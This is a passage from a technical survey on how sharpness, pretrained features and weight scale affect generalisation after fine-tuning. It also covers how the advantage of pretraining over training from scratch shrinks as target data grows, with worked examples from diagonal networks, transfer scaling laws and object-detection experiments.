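In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. To study fine-tuning, they compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. All but one had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, with different hyperparameters. Sharpness didn't identify the versions with the lowest error on ImageNet. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, the flatter models consistently did worse.

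The learning rate probably explains this reversal. A high learning rate tends to produce flatter solutions, but it also damages pretrained features that work well on unusual images. Sharpness in these models mostly reflected the learning rate, whether or not a high rate helped.

They also examined 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same language task with different random seeds. All 50 did about equally well on the ordinary test set, but their error rates on one harder test set ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. Even among small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 to at most 1% training error, sharpness tracked test error only within groups of residual networks that used the same data augmentation. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation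 between ordinary sharpness and the generalisation gap.

#### Replies

Defenders of flatness say these tests measure the wrong thing. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) mixed CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Sharpness measured layer by layer predicted which mixtures would do well, but sharpness over the whole network did not. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new definition of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation.

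Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, return to the PAC-Bayes idea that sharpness matters only together with a measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights. An earlier survey of over 10,000 networks combined the two in fixed formulas, which had rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398 with the generalisation gap. Instead of choosing a formula, Cheng and colleagues predict that if one network is both flatter and simpler than another, it should have the smaller gap, and they count how often this prediction fails.

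With suitable measures, the link between flatness and generalisation held well in most settings. Measuring flatness by adding fairly large noise to the weights often worked much better than computing the curvature at a point, which could fail entirely. Measuring complexity from the network's outputs was more robust than measuring it from the weights. Some settings remained unexplained.

The networks in that study differed in their hyperparameters and optimisers. For pretraining, the question is whether flatness explains differences between starting points, and the evidence for that is less favourable. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) compared fine-tuned networks at the same training loss. Among networks from the same pretrained checkpoint, flatter solutions had lower test error. Across checkpoints, that trend could even reverse, and networks with similar test errors could differ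 in sharpness by almost a factor of two. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that image transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet generalised significantly better than those trained only on the standard version, although their minima were as sharp or sharper.

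## How pretrained features change which solution is learned

In ordinary linear regression, pretrained weights only set the starting point, and gradient descent ends at the solution closest to that point that fits the data. In a two-layer network, the first layer turns the input into features and the second combines them, so pretraining also affects how strong each feature is when fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning then uses the strong features more than the weak ones, even if the second layer is reset to zero.

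### Two weights for each coefficient

The simplest model that behaves this way is the diagonal linear network. For each input number x_d it has a first-layer weight u_d and a second-layer weight v_d, and its output is

Σ u_d·v_d·x_d

The output is still linear in the input, with coefficients β_d = u_d·v_d. Each input number serves as one feature, and the size of u_d is the strength of that feature. (Some of the theorems below concern a version with two such products per input, one subtracted from the other, so that the output can be zero when the weights are not.)

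Writing each coefficient as a product changes how it trains. If gradient descent takes very small steps, a coefficient moves at the rate

dβ_d/dt = −(u_d² + v_d²)·∂L/∂β_d

where the last factor is the slope of the loss in that coefficient. For the same slope, a coefficient with large weights moves faster than one with small weights.

If all the weights start large, training changes them only slightly relative to their size. The factor u_d² + v_d² stays nearly constant, the features stay as they were, and the model trains like ordinary linear regression. In this lazy regime, training from scratch leads to the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which tends to spread the answer over many coefficients.

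If all the weights start tiny, each coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, so a few coefficients fit the data before the others have moved much. This is the rich regime, in which training changes the features. When training from scratch, this regime leads to the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which is usually sparse (most coefficients are zero).

If the only training example has input (1, 2) and correct output 2, the lazy solution has weights (0.4, 0.8) and the rich one has weights (0, 1). The rich solution is sparse, so it generalises better if only a few inputs matter, but the lazy one may do better if many do.

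### Pretrained coefficients set the price of each feature

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, work out how pretraining alters these preferences. They pretrain a diagonal network from tiny weights until it fits the source data exactly. They then reset the second layer to a small constant γ and arrange the products of the weights so that the network outputs zero. Only the first layer carries over from pretraining.

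The effect is easiest to see with γ = 0. Training never changes the difference u_d² − v_d², so pretraining from tiny weights leaves u_d and v_d about equal in size, and u_d² is about the size of the pretrained coefficient. Suppose the first layer then barely changes during fine-tuning. Only the second layer moves, starting from zero, and the minimum-distance result says that it ends at the fit with the smallest Σv_d². Since v_d = β_d/u_d, fine-tuning minimises

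Σ β_d² / |β_d(pretrained)|

A coefficient that was large after pretraining is cheap to use again, and one that was small is expensive.

For example, suppose the target data consist of one equation, β₁ + β₂ = 1, and the pretrained coefficients are 9 and 1. The penalty is β₁²/9 + β₂², and its minimum on that line is (0.9, 0.1). Training from scratch treats both coefficients the same and gives (0.5, 0.5). If the true coefficients are (1, 0), the squared errors are 0.02 for fine-tuning and 0.5 for training from scratch, although both fit the training data perfectly. If the true coefficients are (0, 1), fine-tuning has the larger error, 1.62 against 0.5.

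Transfer works differently in ordinary linear regression, where gradient descent starting at (9, 1) would end at (4.5, −3.5), the nearest point on the line. That point is far from the truth in both cases. The diagonal network keeps the information that the first input mattered nine times as much as the second, but not the values of the weights.

When the first layer can change too, the penalty on each coefficient becomes

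a·q(2β/a), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

where a is the size of the pretrained coefficient plus γ². These are its values for target coefficients of 1 and 2:

| a | Penalty at β = 1 | Penalty at β = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | 20.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 17.8 | 38.4 | 2.2 |

The penalty behaves like a square when the ratio is 4, as in the lazy regime, and like an absolute value when the ratio is 2, as in the rich regime. So the same network is in the lazy regime for strong pretrained features and in the rich regime for almost unused ones. It can therefore reuse its pretrained features and still learn a few new ones when the pretrained ones are not enough.

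Lippl and Lindsey compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on tasks with 1,000 inputs, where the source and target tasks each depended on 40. When the tasks shared 20 or 30 of these inputs, fine-tuning both layers beat training from scratch. It also beat fine-tuning only the second layer, which can reuse features but doesn't favour a sparse set of new ones. When the tasks shared all 40, fine-tuning only the second layer did about as well as fine-tuning both.

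A network can prefer both pretrained features and few features only to a limited extent. When the target coefficient rises by 1%, the penalty rises by 2% if it is a square and by 1% if it is an absolute value, which favours few features. When the pretrained coefficient rises by 1%, the penalty changes by between −1% (strong dependence on pretraining) and 0% (none). With γ = 0, doubling both coefficients always doubles the penalty, so the two percentages must add up to 1%, and a stronger preference for sparsity means a weaker dependence on pretraining.

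Between the extremes, a network can have some of each. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection, because it suits a target task that needs only a few of the pretrained features. When the source and target coefficients were of similar size, their diagonal networks did not show it and hardly benefited when the target task needed fewer of the 40 inputs. Multiplying all the weights by a factor below 1 after pretraining fixed this by moving the features down the table, where the ratio is closer to 2 but the pretrained size still matters.

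### What the scale of each layer does

Lippl and Lindsey assumed that pretraining begins from tiny weights of equal size in both layers. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, by Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, drops this assumption. In their version, the strength a that each feature has at the start of fine-tuning depends on three settings:

a = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β(pretrained)/c)²)) + γ²

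Here c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The parameter λ, between −1 and 1, compares the initial sizes of the two layers and is negative if the first is smaller. As before, γ is the size of the second layer after its reset.

If c is very large, the pretrained coefficient hardly affects a, so every feature is equally strong and pretraining makes no difference. A large γ has the same effect. If c is tiny and γ is zero, a is about 2(1 + λ) times the size of the pretrained coefficient. Setting λ to −0.9 instead of 0 then makes every feature a tenth as strong.

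λ affects fine-tuning because the second layer is reset after pretraining. If the first layer starts out small, pretraining builds most of each coefficient in the second layer, and the reset erases it. The features left in the first layer are weak and have to grow again, which puts fine-tuning in the rich regime. If the first layer starts out large, it keeps strong features and fine-tuning stays in the lazy regime. In a diagonal network, λ has no effect on the function that pretraining learns, so two networks pretrained with different λ can give identical answers on the source task but generalise differently after fine-tuning.

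Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes, and computed which one had the lowest error on three kinds of target task:

| Regime | Penalty | Settings that lead to it | Task where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Σ\|β\| | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Few relevant features, none shared with the source task |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Σβ²/\|β(pretrained)\| | c near 0, λ near 1 | All the features of the source task |
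| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Σβ² | Large c or large γ | None of the three |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the first two | Intermediate λ, small c and γ | A few of the source task's features |

The third row shows that a network with badly scaled weights can learn the source task perfectly and still pass on nothing useful. In this wider family, the two percentages add up to anything between 1 and 2. They add up to 2 in the third row, where fine-tuning prefers neither few features nor pretrained ones. No setting combines full dependence on pretraining with full preference for sparsity.

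The error curves behind the last column come from the replica method, a calculation from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general. The researchers also trained diagonal networks directly, and the results agreed with the calculations. Most of these calculations assume that pretraining recovered the source task exactly. With too little source data for that, a negative λ can help even if the two tasks share all their features, because it lets fine-tuning correct small errors from pretraining.

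### Fine-tuning that keeps the pretrained predictions

Resetting the last layer matches the usual practice in image classification. Other fine-tuning, such as further training of a language model to predict text, keeps the whole network. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study this case. Their target has d inputs, of which s matter, and fine-tuning starts from a pretrained set of non-zero coefficients. As the difference in size between the layers shrinks towards zero, fine-tuning on noiseless data minimises

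Σ |β_j| over the coefficients that were zero, plus Σ (|β_i| − sign(β_i(pretrained))·β_i) over the inherited ones

The penalty is zero for an inherited coefficient that keeps its sign, however large it becomes. It is 2|β_i| for one that reverses sign and |β_j| for a new coefficient.

The penalty on each change reflects how long the change takes. A new coefficient starts with weights near zero and grows roughly exponentially, which is slow at first. An inherited coefficient already has large weights and adjusts almost at once. Reversing its sign takes about twice as long as growing a new coefficient, because it must shrink to nearly zero and then grow again.

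In the example with β₁ + β₂ = 1, suppose pretraining left the coefficients at (9, 0) or (0.1, 0). The penalty is then |β₂| for any positive β₁, so fine-tuning ends at (1, 0). From (−9, 0), a positive β₁ is penalised twice as heavily as β₂, so fine-tuning ends at (0, 1). When fine-tuning keeps the pretrained predictions, as here, the signs of the pretrained coefficients matter and, to a first approximation, their sizes do not. The reverse is true when the second layer is reset.

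Declèves and colleagues prove that without noise, fine-tuning recovers the true coefficients exactly, with high probability, from about

s + f + m·log d

examples, up to a constant factor. Here m counts the relevant coefficients that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f counts the irrelevant ones it passed on. Finding a relevant input among d candidates takes about log d examples. Fitting its coefficient, once its identity is known, takes about one. Pretraining removes the cost of the search for every input that it identified correctly.

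Take d = 10,000 inputs, of which s = 50 matter. Without any hint about which ones they are, the standard count is about s·log(d/s), or 265. With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, the formula for fine-tuning gives:

| What pretraining passed on | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 45 relevant inputs with the right signs | 96 |
| The same 45, of which 20 have the wrong sign | 280 |
| The 45 with the right signs, plus 200 irrelevant inputs | 296 |
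| Nothing | 511 |

The last row should be near 265, since fine-tuning from nothing is the same as training from scratch. It differs because of the unknown constants and the looser logarithm in the theorem, so only large differences between such counts are meaningful. The formula still shows how errors in pretraining reduce its advantage. Each wrong sign or missing input adds about nine examples here, and each irrelevant input adds one.

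#### Noisy labels

If the target labels contain noise, the solution that fits them exactly has to use irrelevant inputs to reproduce the noise. The formula for the final solution is then not useful, and we need to know whether training passes through a good solution before it reaches the final one.

In the limit that Declèves and colleagues analyse, training moves in jumps. The network first refits the inherited coefficients to the target data without reversing any signs, so any coefficient with the wrong sign drops to zero. The coefficients then stay fixed while each zero coefficient accumulates a running total of its gradient. When a total reaches 1 or −1, that coefficient becomes nonzero and the network refits. The total has to move by 1 for a coefficient that was missing at the start, and by 2 for one that started with the wrong sign.

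Relevant inputs build up their totals faster than irrelevant ones because they explain part of the remaining error. With enough examples, all the missing relevant inputs therefore enter before any new irrelevant one, and training should stop at that point. The proposed rule is to stop when the gradient of the next new input to enter is too small to distinguish from chance.

One run had 300 inputs, 40 of them relevant, and 220 training examples. Its test loss was lowest at the 33rd jump and more than 2,000 times higher by the end of training, when 297 of the 300 coefficients were in use. In a smaller run with four relevant inputs missing, all four entered before any irrelevant input, and the rule then rejected the first irrelevant one.

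The guarantee with noise is weaker than the one without. It needs about m² + m·f more examples, which is 25 in the first row of the table but 1,025 in the third. Declèves and colleagues suspect that these terms come from their proof and not from the training. Inherited irrelevant inputs may also remain in the final network. Fine-tuning does not penalise them, and collecting more data does not remove them in general.

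An explicit penalty can avoid this problem. The weighted lasso penalises the absolute size of every coefficient, but less heavily for the inputs that pretraining used. Because the penalty is never zero, it can still remove irrelevant inherited inputs, and wrong signs do not affect it. In simulations with 20 relevant inputs out of 260 and 140 examples, fine-tuning usually found exactly the right inputs when pretraining had missed few of them. Its success rate fell sharply as pretraining missed more, while the weighted lasso's fell more gradually. So the implicit regularisation from a good start can match an explicit penalty, but it works less well when pretraining missed many relevant inputs.

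### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

The features of a diagonal network are fixed in advance, since each one is an input coordinate. In a network of rectified linear units, each hidden unit responds to a direction in the input space, and training has to find that direction. Boursier and Flammarion analyse training in which the output weights learn much faster than the hidden weights, and show that it finds the direction of a single missing feature.

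In this set-up, the target function is the sum of m + 1 such units. Pretraining has found m of the directions exactly, and the last hidden unit has a random direction and a very small size. Under this training, each unit's size stays fixed, and its direction changes at a speed inversely proportional to the square of that size. The small unit therefore turns towards the missing direction long before the much larger pretrained units have turned appreciably.

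Fine-tuning has only one direction left to learn, so it needs on the order of d examples, where d is the input dimension. Any method that learns all m + 1 directions from scratch needs at least on the order of m·d examples, because it has that many unknowns to determine. The proof assumes that the true directions are perpendicular to one another and that d is at least of order m². The second condition makes it unlikely that the random unit starts where training would lead it to a wrong direction.

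They also ran an experiment with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples. That is too few examples to learn all 21 directions (10,500 numbers) from scratch, but ample to learn one. All the methods that could change the hidden layer reached nearly zero training loss, so their differences on new data came from which solution each one reached. Two-speed training and an L2-SP penalty on the hidden weights did best. Ordinary fine-tuning at one speed damaged the pretrained directions from the start and overfitted. Training the output layer first and then everything, a common remedy, did well at first but later overfitted too. While one feature is missing, the best output weights for the existing features differ from the true ones. Those weights have to readjust as the network learns the missing feature, and at a single speed the hidden layer changes along with them.

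This result is narrow because pretraining in this model recovers its features perfectly. But the behaviour was similar when the researchers repeated the experiment from a network they had actually pretrained. L2-SP performed much worse when it penalised all the weights instead of only the hidden ones.

### Imperfect pretraining in very wide networks

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, study transfer learning when the pretraining data are limited. They let the number of hidden units go to infinity, scaled so that the features can still change, and control how rich each stage of training is. In their simplest case, a two-layer linear network learns one linear function in pretraining and another on the target data. They freeze the features after pretraining and train only the output layer, which amounts to very lazy fine-tuning.

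With unlimited pretraining data, the features become more sensitive along one direction, that of the source function. If χ measures the extra sensitivity, α the alignment between source and target functions (1 if they are the same), and ν the number of target examples divided by the input dimension, their formula for the test loss simplifies to

(1 − ν)·[1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)]

Without pretraining, the loss is 1 − ν, the same as for noiseless linear regression starting from zero. In this limit, pretraining never increases the loss. With ν = 0.2 and χ = 10, it cuts the loss from 0.80 to 0.09 if the two functions are the same, and to 0.62 if α is 0.5.

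Pretraining that is too rich can do harm. As the richness grows without limit, the features collapse onto a single direction. Even with perfect source data, the frozen network can then learn only the part of the target along that direction, so its loss is 1 − α². For α = 0.8, the loss is 0.36 regardless of the number of target examples, and training from scratch does better once ν exceeds 0.64. With too few source examples, the single direction is also partly noise. With half as many source examples as input dimensions, the loss is typically 0.5 even if the two tasks are identical.

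The theory also covers nonlinear two-layer networks that keep changing their features during fine-tuning, and its predictions matched real networks with 20,000 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on two classes with 10,000 images lowered the test loss on two other classes with 200 images, however rich the second stage was. On artificial tasks, pretraining on a linear function helped with a quadratic one, but pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not, apparently because the network had learned fine detail that the simpler task did not need.

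### Tests on deep networks

The theories all predict that the size of the weights before fine-tuning affects generalisation. Lippl and Lindsey tested this in a deep network by pretraining a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuning it to tell the other two apart. Multiplying the weights by a factor below 1 before fine-tuning improved accuracy. To check the reason, they measured how many dimensions the network's activations occupied. In the rescaled ResNets, this number was lower after fine-tuning than before, and almost all of the remaining dimensions came from the pretrained network, as expected under nested feature selection.

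Rescaling a vision transformer in either direction lowered its accuracy. Its activations already showed the pattern without any rescaling. Lippl and Lindsey take this as evidence that nested selection is the best regime for both architectures, but say their theory cannot explain why the two need different scales. A practitioner would have to find the right scale by trial.

Anguita and colleagues used the same split of CIFAR-100, with 98 classes for pretraining and 2 for fine-tuning, and repeated it for fifty random choices of classes. They changed one scale at a time:

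| Change | Effect on fine-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smaller weights before pretraining in all but the last of the four stages | Better |
| Larger weights throughout the network before pretraining | Worse |
| Smaller final layer after pretraining | Better with intermediate amounts of target data |

All three effects are in the direction the diagonal network predicts. Smaller early layers still helped with a 60/40 split of the classes, with another optimiser (though less), and on photographs of house numbers, a less similar target. A one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, also tended to generalise better when its input embeddings started small. But the individual scales did not always fall in a consistent order, and the researchers could not measure how many features the two image tasks shared.

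Part of the benefit of smaller weights may be a learning-rate effect. ResNets use batch normalisation, which standardises the activations inside the network. Multiplying the weights just before a normalisation layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged, but it changes how far a gradient step of a given size moves the function. Anguita and colleagues also suggest that the inconsistent order may reflect an interaction between the scale of the weights and the optimiser.

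The learning rate can also change the regime directly. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that in diagonal networks, a large learning rate in fine-tuning pushes training towards the rich regime, while a small one keeps it lazy and preserves more of the pretrained features. The paper also links this effect to the problems with overtrained base models. A deep network's regime therefore depends on weight scale, learning rate and architecture together, and none of these theories predicts it in advance for a given network.

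The idea that pretraining makes some features easier to use than others has the best support in deep networks, because changes of scale had the predicted effect in ResNets and the activations changed as expected. The sample counts carry over much less well because they depend on inputs that vary independently and on a clear line between relevant and irrelevant features, which photographs and text do not have. Declèves and colleagues ran all their experiments on artificial data of this kind, so the claim that fine-tuning preserves the signs of pretrained coefficients and ignores their sizes has not yet been tested in a deep network.

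## How the advantage shrinks as target data grows

If a fine-tuned network and a network trained from scratch fit the training set equally well, the advantage of fine-tuning is the difference between their generalisation gaps. A gap is almost never negative, so the advantage can't be larger than the gap of the network trained from scratch. If that network has a training error of zero and a test error of 20%, fine-tuning can lower the test error by at most 20 percentage points. If more data lowers its test error to 2%, that limit falls to 2 points.

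For a network of fixed size, more data usually narrows the gap between training and test error, because accidental patterns become rarer as the sample grows. In the linear model with noisy labels, however, test error rose as the number of examples approached the number of weights, and fell only after that. With enough data, the gap approaches zero, and so does the regularising advantage.

The difference in error between the two starts can also shrink toward zero while the ratio of their errors stays the same. This happens in the noiseless linear model, where the error from every start contains the same factor, 1 − n/d, which falls as examples are added.

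With unlimited data, the advantage disappears only if the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch reach the same training error. If pretraining also helps the network fit the training data, part of the advantage can remain however much data is added, as it seemed to when Erhan and colleagues trained on a practically endless stream of digits.

### Three meanings of "catching up"

Training from scratch can catch up with fine-tuning in three senses, usually at different amounts of data.

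Fine-tuning can lose its advantage in generalisation gap and still give a lower test error. In the texture study, the network trained from scratch on photographs of materials had a smaller gap than the fine-tuned one with 5% or more of the data, but its test error was higher even with all the data.

The test errors can meet. Most papers measure this, because beyond that point a pretrained model no longer improves accuracy. The answer depends on how long the network trains from scratch. He and colleagues trained detectors on all 118,000 COCO images and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding every object and drawing accurate boxes around it. With a ResNet-50, the results were:

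| Training updates | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining gave an advantage of 3.5 points after 180,000 updates, a normal length for fine-tuning, but this had disappeared by 540,000 updates.

Fine-tuning can still save training time when training from scratch reaches the same test error. Kornblith and colleagues measured how long an Inception v4 network took to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). On average across their data sets, fine-tuning took 26 epochs and training from scratch took 444. Measured in training steps, fine-tuning was 17 times faster, and it was still about ten times faster on data sets where both methods ended with similar accuracy.

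*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) describes a case in which almost all of the benefit was speed. Bloem pretrained a transformer on about 20 million synthetic sequences, made by passing random characters through randomly initialised networks, and then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text or Linux source code. It reached a similar loss to a freshly initialised transformer, but about a million sequences sooner. The small difference that remained at the end disappeared at a higher learning rate, although both networks then occasionally became unstable.

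### How much data is a pretrained start worth?

The advantage can also be measured as an amount of target data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), using transformers that predict Python code. They trained some models on Python from random weights. They pretrained others on 24 billion characters of ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then fine-tuned them on Python. They varied both model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude, and stopped each run when its held-out loss was lowest.

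They call their measure the effective data transferred. It is the amount of Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, needs to match the fine-tuned model's test loss, minus the Python used in fine-tuning. If a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters matches one trained from scratch on 50 million, the effective data transferred is 49 million characters.

When target data were scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

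D_T = k·D^α·N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 1.9 × 10⁴, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights. N^0.38 is about 774, so k·N^0.38 is about 14.7 million. With 300,000 characters of Python, D^0.18 is about 9.7, and D_T comes to 142 million characters, or about 470 times the target data. Hernandez and colleagues mark a ratio of roughly 1,000 at this point on their measured curves, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. The ratio of D_T to D falls quickly as target data grow:

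| Python characters for fine-tuning | Pretrained on text | Pretrained on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 470 | 1,800 |
| 3 million | 72 | 230 |
| 30 million | 11 | 28 |

The amount transferred from text grows with the target data, from 142 million characters in the first row to 326 million in the last. But the target data grow a hundredfold over the same range, so pretraining contributes a shrinking share of the total.

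Most of the transfer to Python came from the pretraining text itself, although some Python was probably mixed into that text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether hidden Python explained this, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective data would have doubled. The effective data rose 4.5-fold instead, so the text must have contained much less than 0.3% Python.

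The measurements cover one target language and one architecture. The learning rates came from earlier work on training language models from scratch, and a few attempts with other rates on large models and small data sets did not help. On the smallest data sets, training ended before the learning rate finished warming up, which may have distorted the results.

#### Where the formula stops working

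Hernandez and colleagues define D(N) as the amount of Python that gives a model with N weights 99% of the performance it would have with unlimited Python. The formula fits when the target data are at most a tenth of D(N) and breaks down beyond that, particularly for the models pretrained partly on code.

They give two likely reasons. With plentiful data, the loss curves nearly overlap, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in data. They also expect tuning to matter more with plentiful data, and they did little tuning.

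The formula can't describe a crossover, because k·D^α·N^β is always positive. For a model with 1 million weights and 100 million characters of Python, it gives a D_T of about 100 million, so pretraining should double the effective data. But in the experiments, models of that size did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters.

#### Ossification

Hernandez and colleagues call this reversal ossification, and liken the pretrained weights to a bad initialisation from which the model has trouble recovering. When the target data approached D(N), pretraining reduced the effective data. The small fine-tuned models never matched those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times D(N).

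In this regime the generalisation gap should be small, so a persistently worse test loss suggests a worse fit to the training distribution. Ossification is therefore an optimisation problem, which is compatible with the regularisation account. However, the team did not try to fix ossification with different fine-tuning settings, and they think large models might behave differently. The result also doesn't show that the harm comes specifically from seeing text first, since networks that start from weights trained on part of the target data (a warm start) can also end up worse.

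### Parity on photographs

Experiments with images had already found the same decline. Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 architectures on 12 classification data sets. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations, but by very little on two of the data sets. On Stanford Cars, Inception v4 reached 93.3% accuracy with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. On photographs of 100 kinds of aircraft, it reached 89.0% with fine-tuning and 88.8% from scratch.

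They then trained on subsets of each data set. With very few images, pretraining helped a lot on every data set. On the aircraft data set, training from scratch matched fine-tuning with only 1,600 images, or 16 per class.

He and colleagues ran the corresponding test for object detection. At each size below the full data set, they retuned the hyperparameters for the pretrained detector and reused them for the random start. The best average precision was:

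| COCO training images | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

A randomly initialised network matched a pretrained one even when both were trained on less than a tenth of COCO, although with 10,000 images it needed 220,000 updates and the pretrained one needed 60,000. Training from scratch stopped matching pretraining somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images.

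The 1,000-image case is a clear example of regularisation. The randomly initialised detector eventually reached the same training loss as the pretrained one, but it scored 3.5 on new images, compared with 9.9 for the pretrained one. Unequal tuning explains only part of this gap, since searching for the best settings for the random start raised its score to just 5.4.

With its original training settings, the pretrained detector overfitted on 35,000 images. It reached a score of 36.3 only after training used a wider range of image sizes, which is an ordinary form of regularisation, and a different learning-rate schedule. A randomly initialised detector trained with the same new settings matched that score.

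The number of images can be a misleading measure of how much target data there is. On PASCAL VOC, another object-detection dataset, the model trained from scratch scored 77.6 and the pretrained one 82.7, and longer training did not close the gap. VOC has about 15,000 training images, more than the 10,000 from COCO that were enough for parity. But a VOC image contains 2.3 objects on average and a COCO image about 7, so VOC has roughly 35,000 objects, between the 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000. He and colleagues suspected that having fewer objects and fewer categories had much the same effect as having fewer images.

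These detectors were convolutional networks. *Training Object Detectors From Scratch* (Hong, 2022) found that detectors built on vision transformers also became competitive without pretraining, but only with suitable changes to the architecture and enough epochs. With an existing recipe for training from scratch, a transformer-based detector performed worse than its pretrained counterpart.

### Text classification with millions of examples

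In *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020) looked for the same effect in text. Their models predicted a review's star rating, from one to five, using 6.7 million Yelp reviews and two sets of Amazon reviews, one with 11.9 million and the other with 18.6 million. They compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which is a pretrained transformer, with an LSTM trained from random weights. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

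On Yelp, with a four-layer LSTM and the larger RoBERTa, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Share of the reviews used for training | LSTM from scratch | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| 10% | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| 90% | 76.4 | 78.9 |

As the target data grew, the pretrained model's advantage fell from 9 points to 2.5 on Yelp and from just under 5 points to about 1.3 on the two Amazon sets. An LSTM that used RoBERTa's word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word piece) came even closer to the pretrained model, within 1.7 points on Yelp and 1 point on the Amazon sets.

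In the same results, the advantage is nearly gone when measured by the mistakes pretraining prevents, but still large when measured by the labels it replaces. RoBERTa trained on 1% of the Yelp reviews was as accurate as the LSTM trained on 90% of them. Both accuracy curves are so flat at the right-hand end that a difference of 2.5 points corresponds to a very large number of reviews. Hernandez and colleagues encountered the same sensitivity in their high-data regime.

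The gap between the large RoBERTa and the LSTM also reflects architecture and size as well as pretraining. RoBERTa has 304 million weights and the LSTM 4.8 million, and Wang and colleagues didn't train RoBERTa from scratch. They also chose when to stop training by looking at test accuracy, which slightly inflates every model's score. Their study shows that a small network without pretraining can become competitive when labels are plentiful, which is useful in practice because the LSTM ran at least 20 times faster. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly the effect of a pretrained start fades.

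### A floor that more pretraining data can't remove

More target data reduces the value of pretraining. More pretraining data doesn't necessarily restore it. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained image networks on computer-generated scenes, which come with free labels in any quantity, and fine-tuned them on real photographs. For a fixed amount of target data, the test error followed

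error ≈ D·n^(−α) + C

Here n is the number of pretraining images. Mikami and colleagues fitted α and C separately to each case and kept D fixed at 0.48. Their D and α are unrelated to those of Hernandez and colleagues. As n grows, the first term vanishes and the error levels off at C, which they call the transfer gap. The law fitted most combinations of four pretraining tasks and three target tasks, and still held when they raised the number of synthetic images to 1.28 million.

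If C is 0.30 and an application needs an error of 0.10, no number of these synthetic images will be enough. The options are to change the images, use a bigger model or collect more target data. C fell roughly as a power of model size. Varying the lighting, the backgrounds and the number of objects also lowered it. Adding surface textures to the objects raised it, possibly because the networks learned to recognise objects by texture instead of shape.

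Their fuller law includes the number of target examples, s:

error ≈ δ·(γ + n^(−α))·s^(−β)

The floor C is δγ·s^(−β), so more target data lowers it but more pretraining data doesn't. The effects of the two kinds of data multiply, as expected when fine-tuning can change every layer. If fine-tuning freezes the pretrained layers, the effects add instead, according to earlier theory, and the errors left over from pretraining remain however many target examples there are.

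Under the multiplicative law, fine-tuning keeps the same proportional advantage at every s, because Mikami and colleagues assume that the error without pretraining also falls as s^(−β), with the same exponent. If β were 0.5 and pretraining halved the error, it would help as much as quadrupling the target data, both at 1,000 examples and at a million. The advantage in percentage points would shrink, but the curves would never meet. In the Python experiments, however, the multiplier fell steadily, and on aircraft and COCO the curves did meet. The law describes small target sets reasonably well, and the team tested it on about 200 to 12,000 images, but it can't be used to find where the curves meet.

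#### Why the pretrained model matters less

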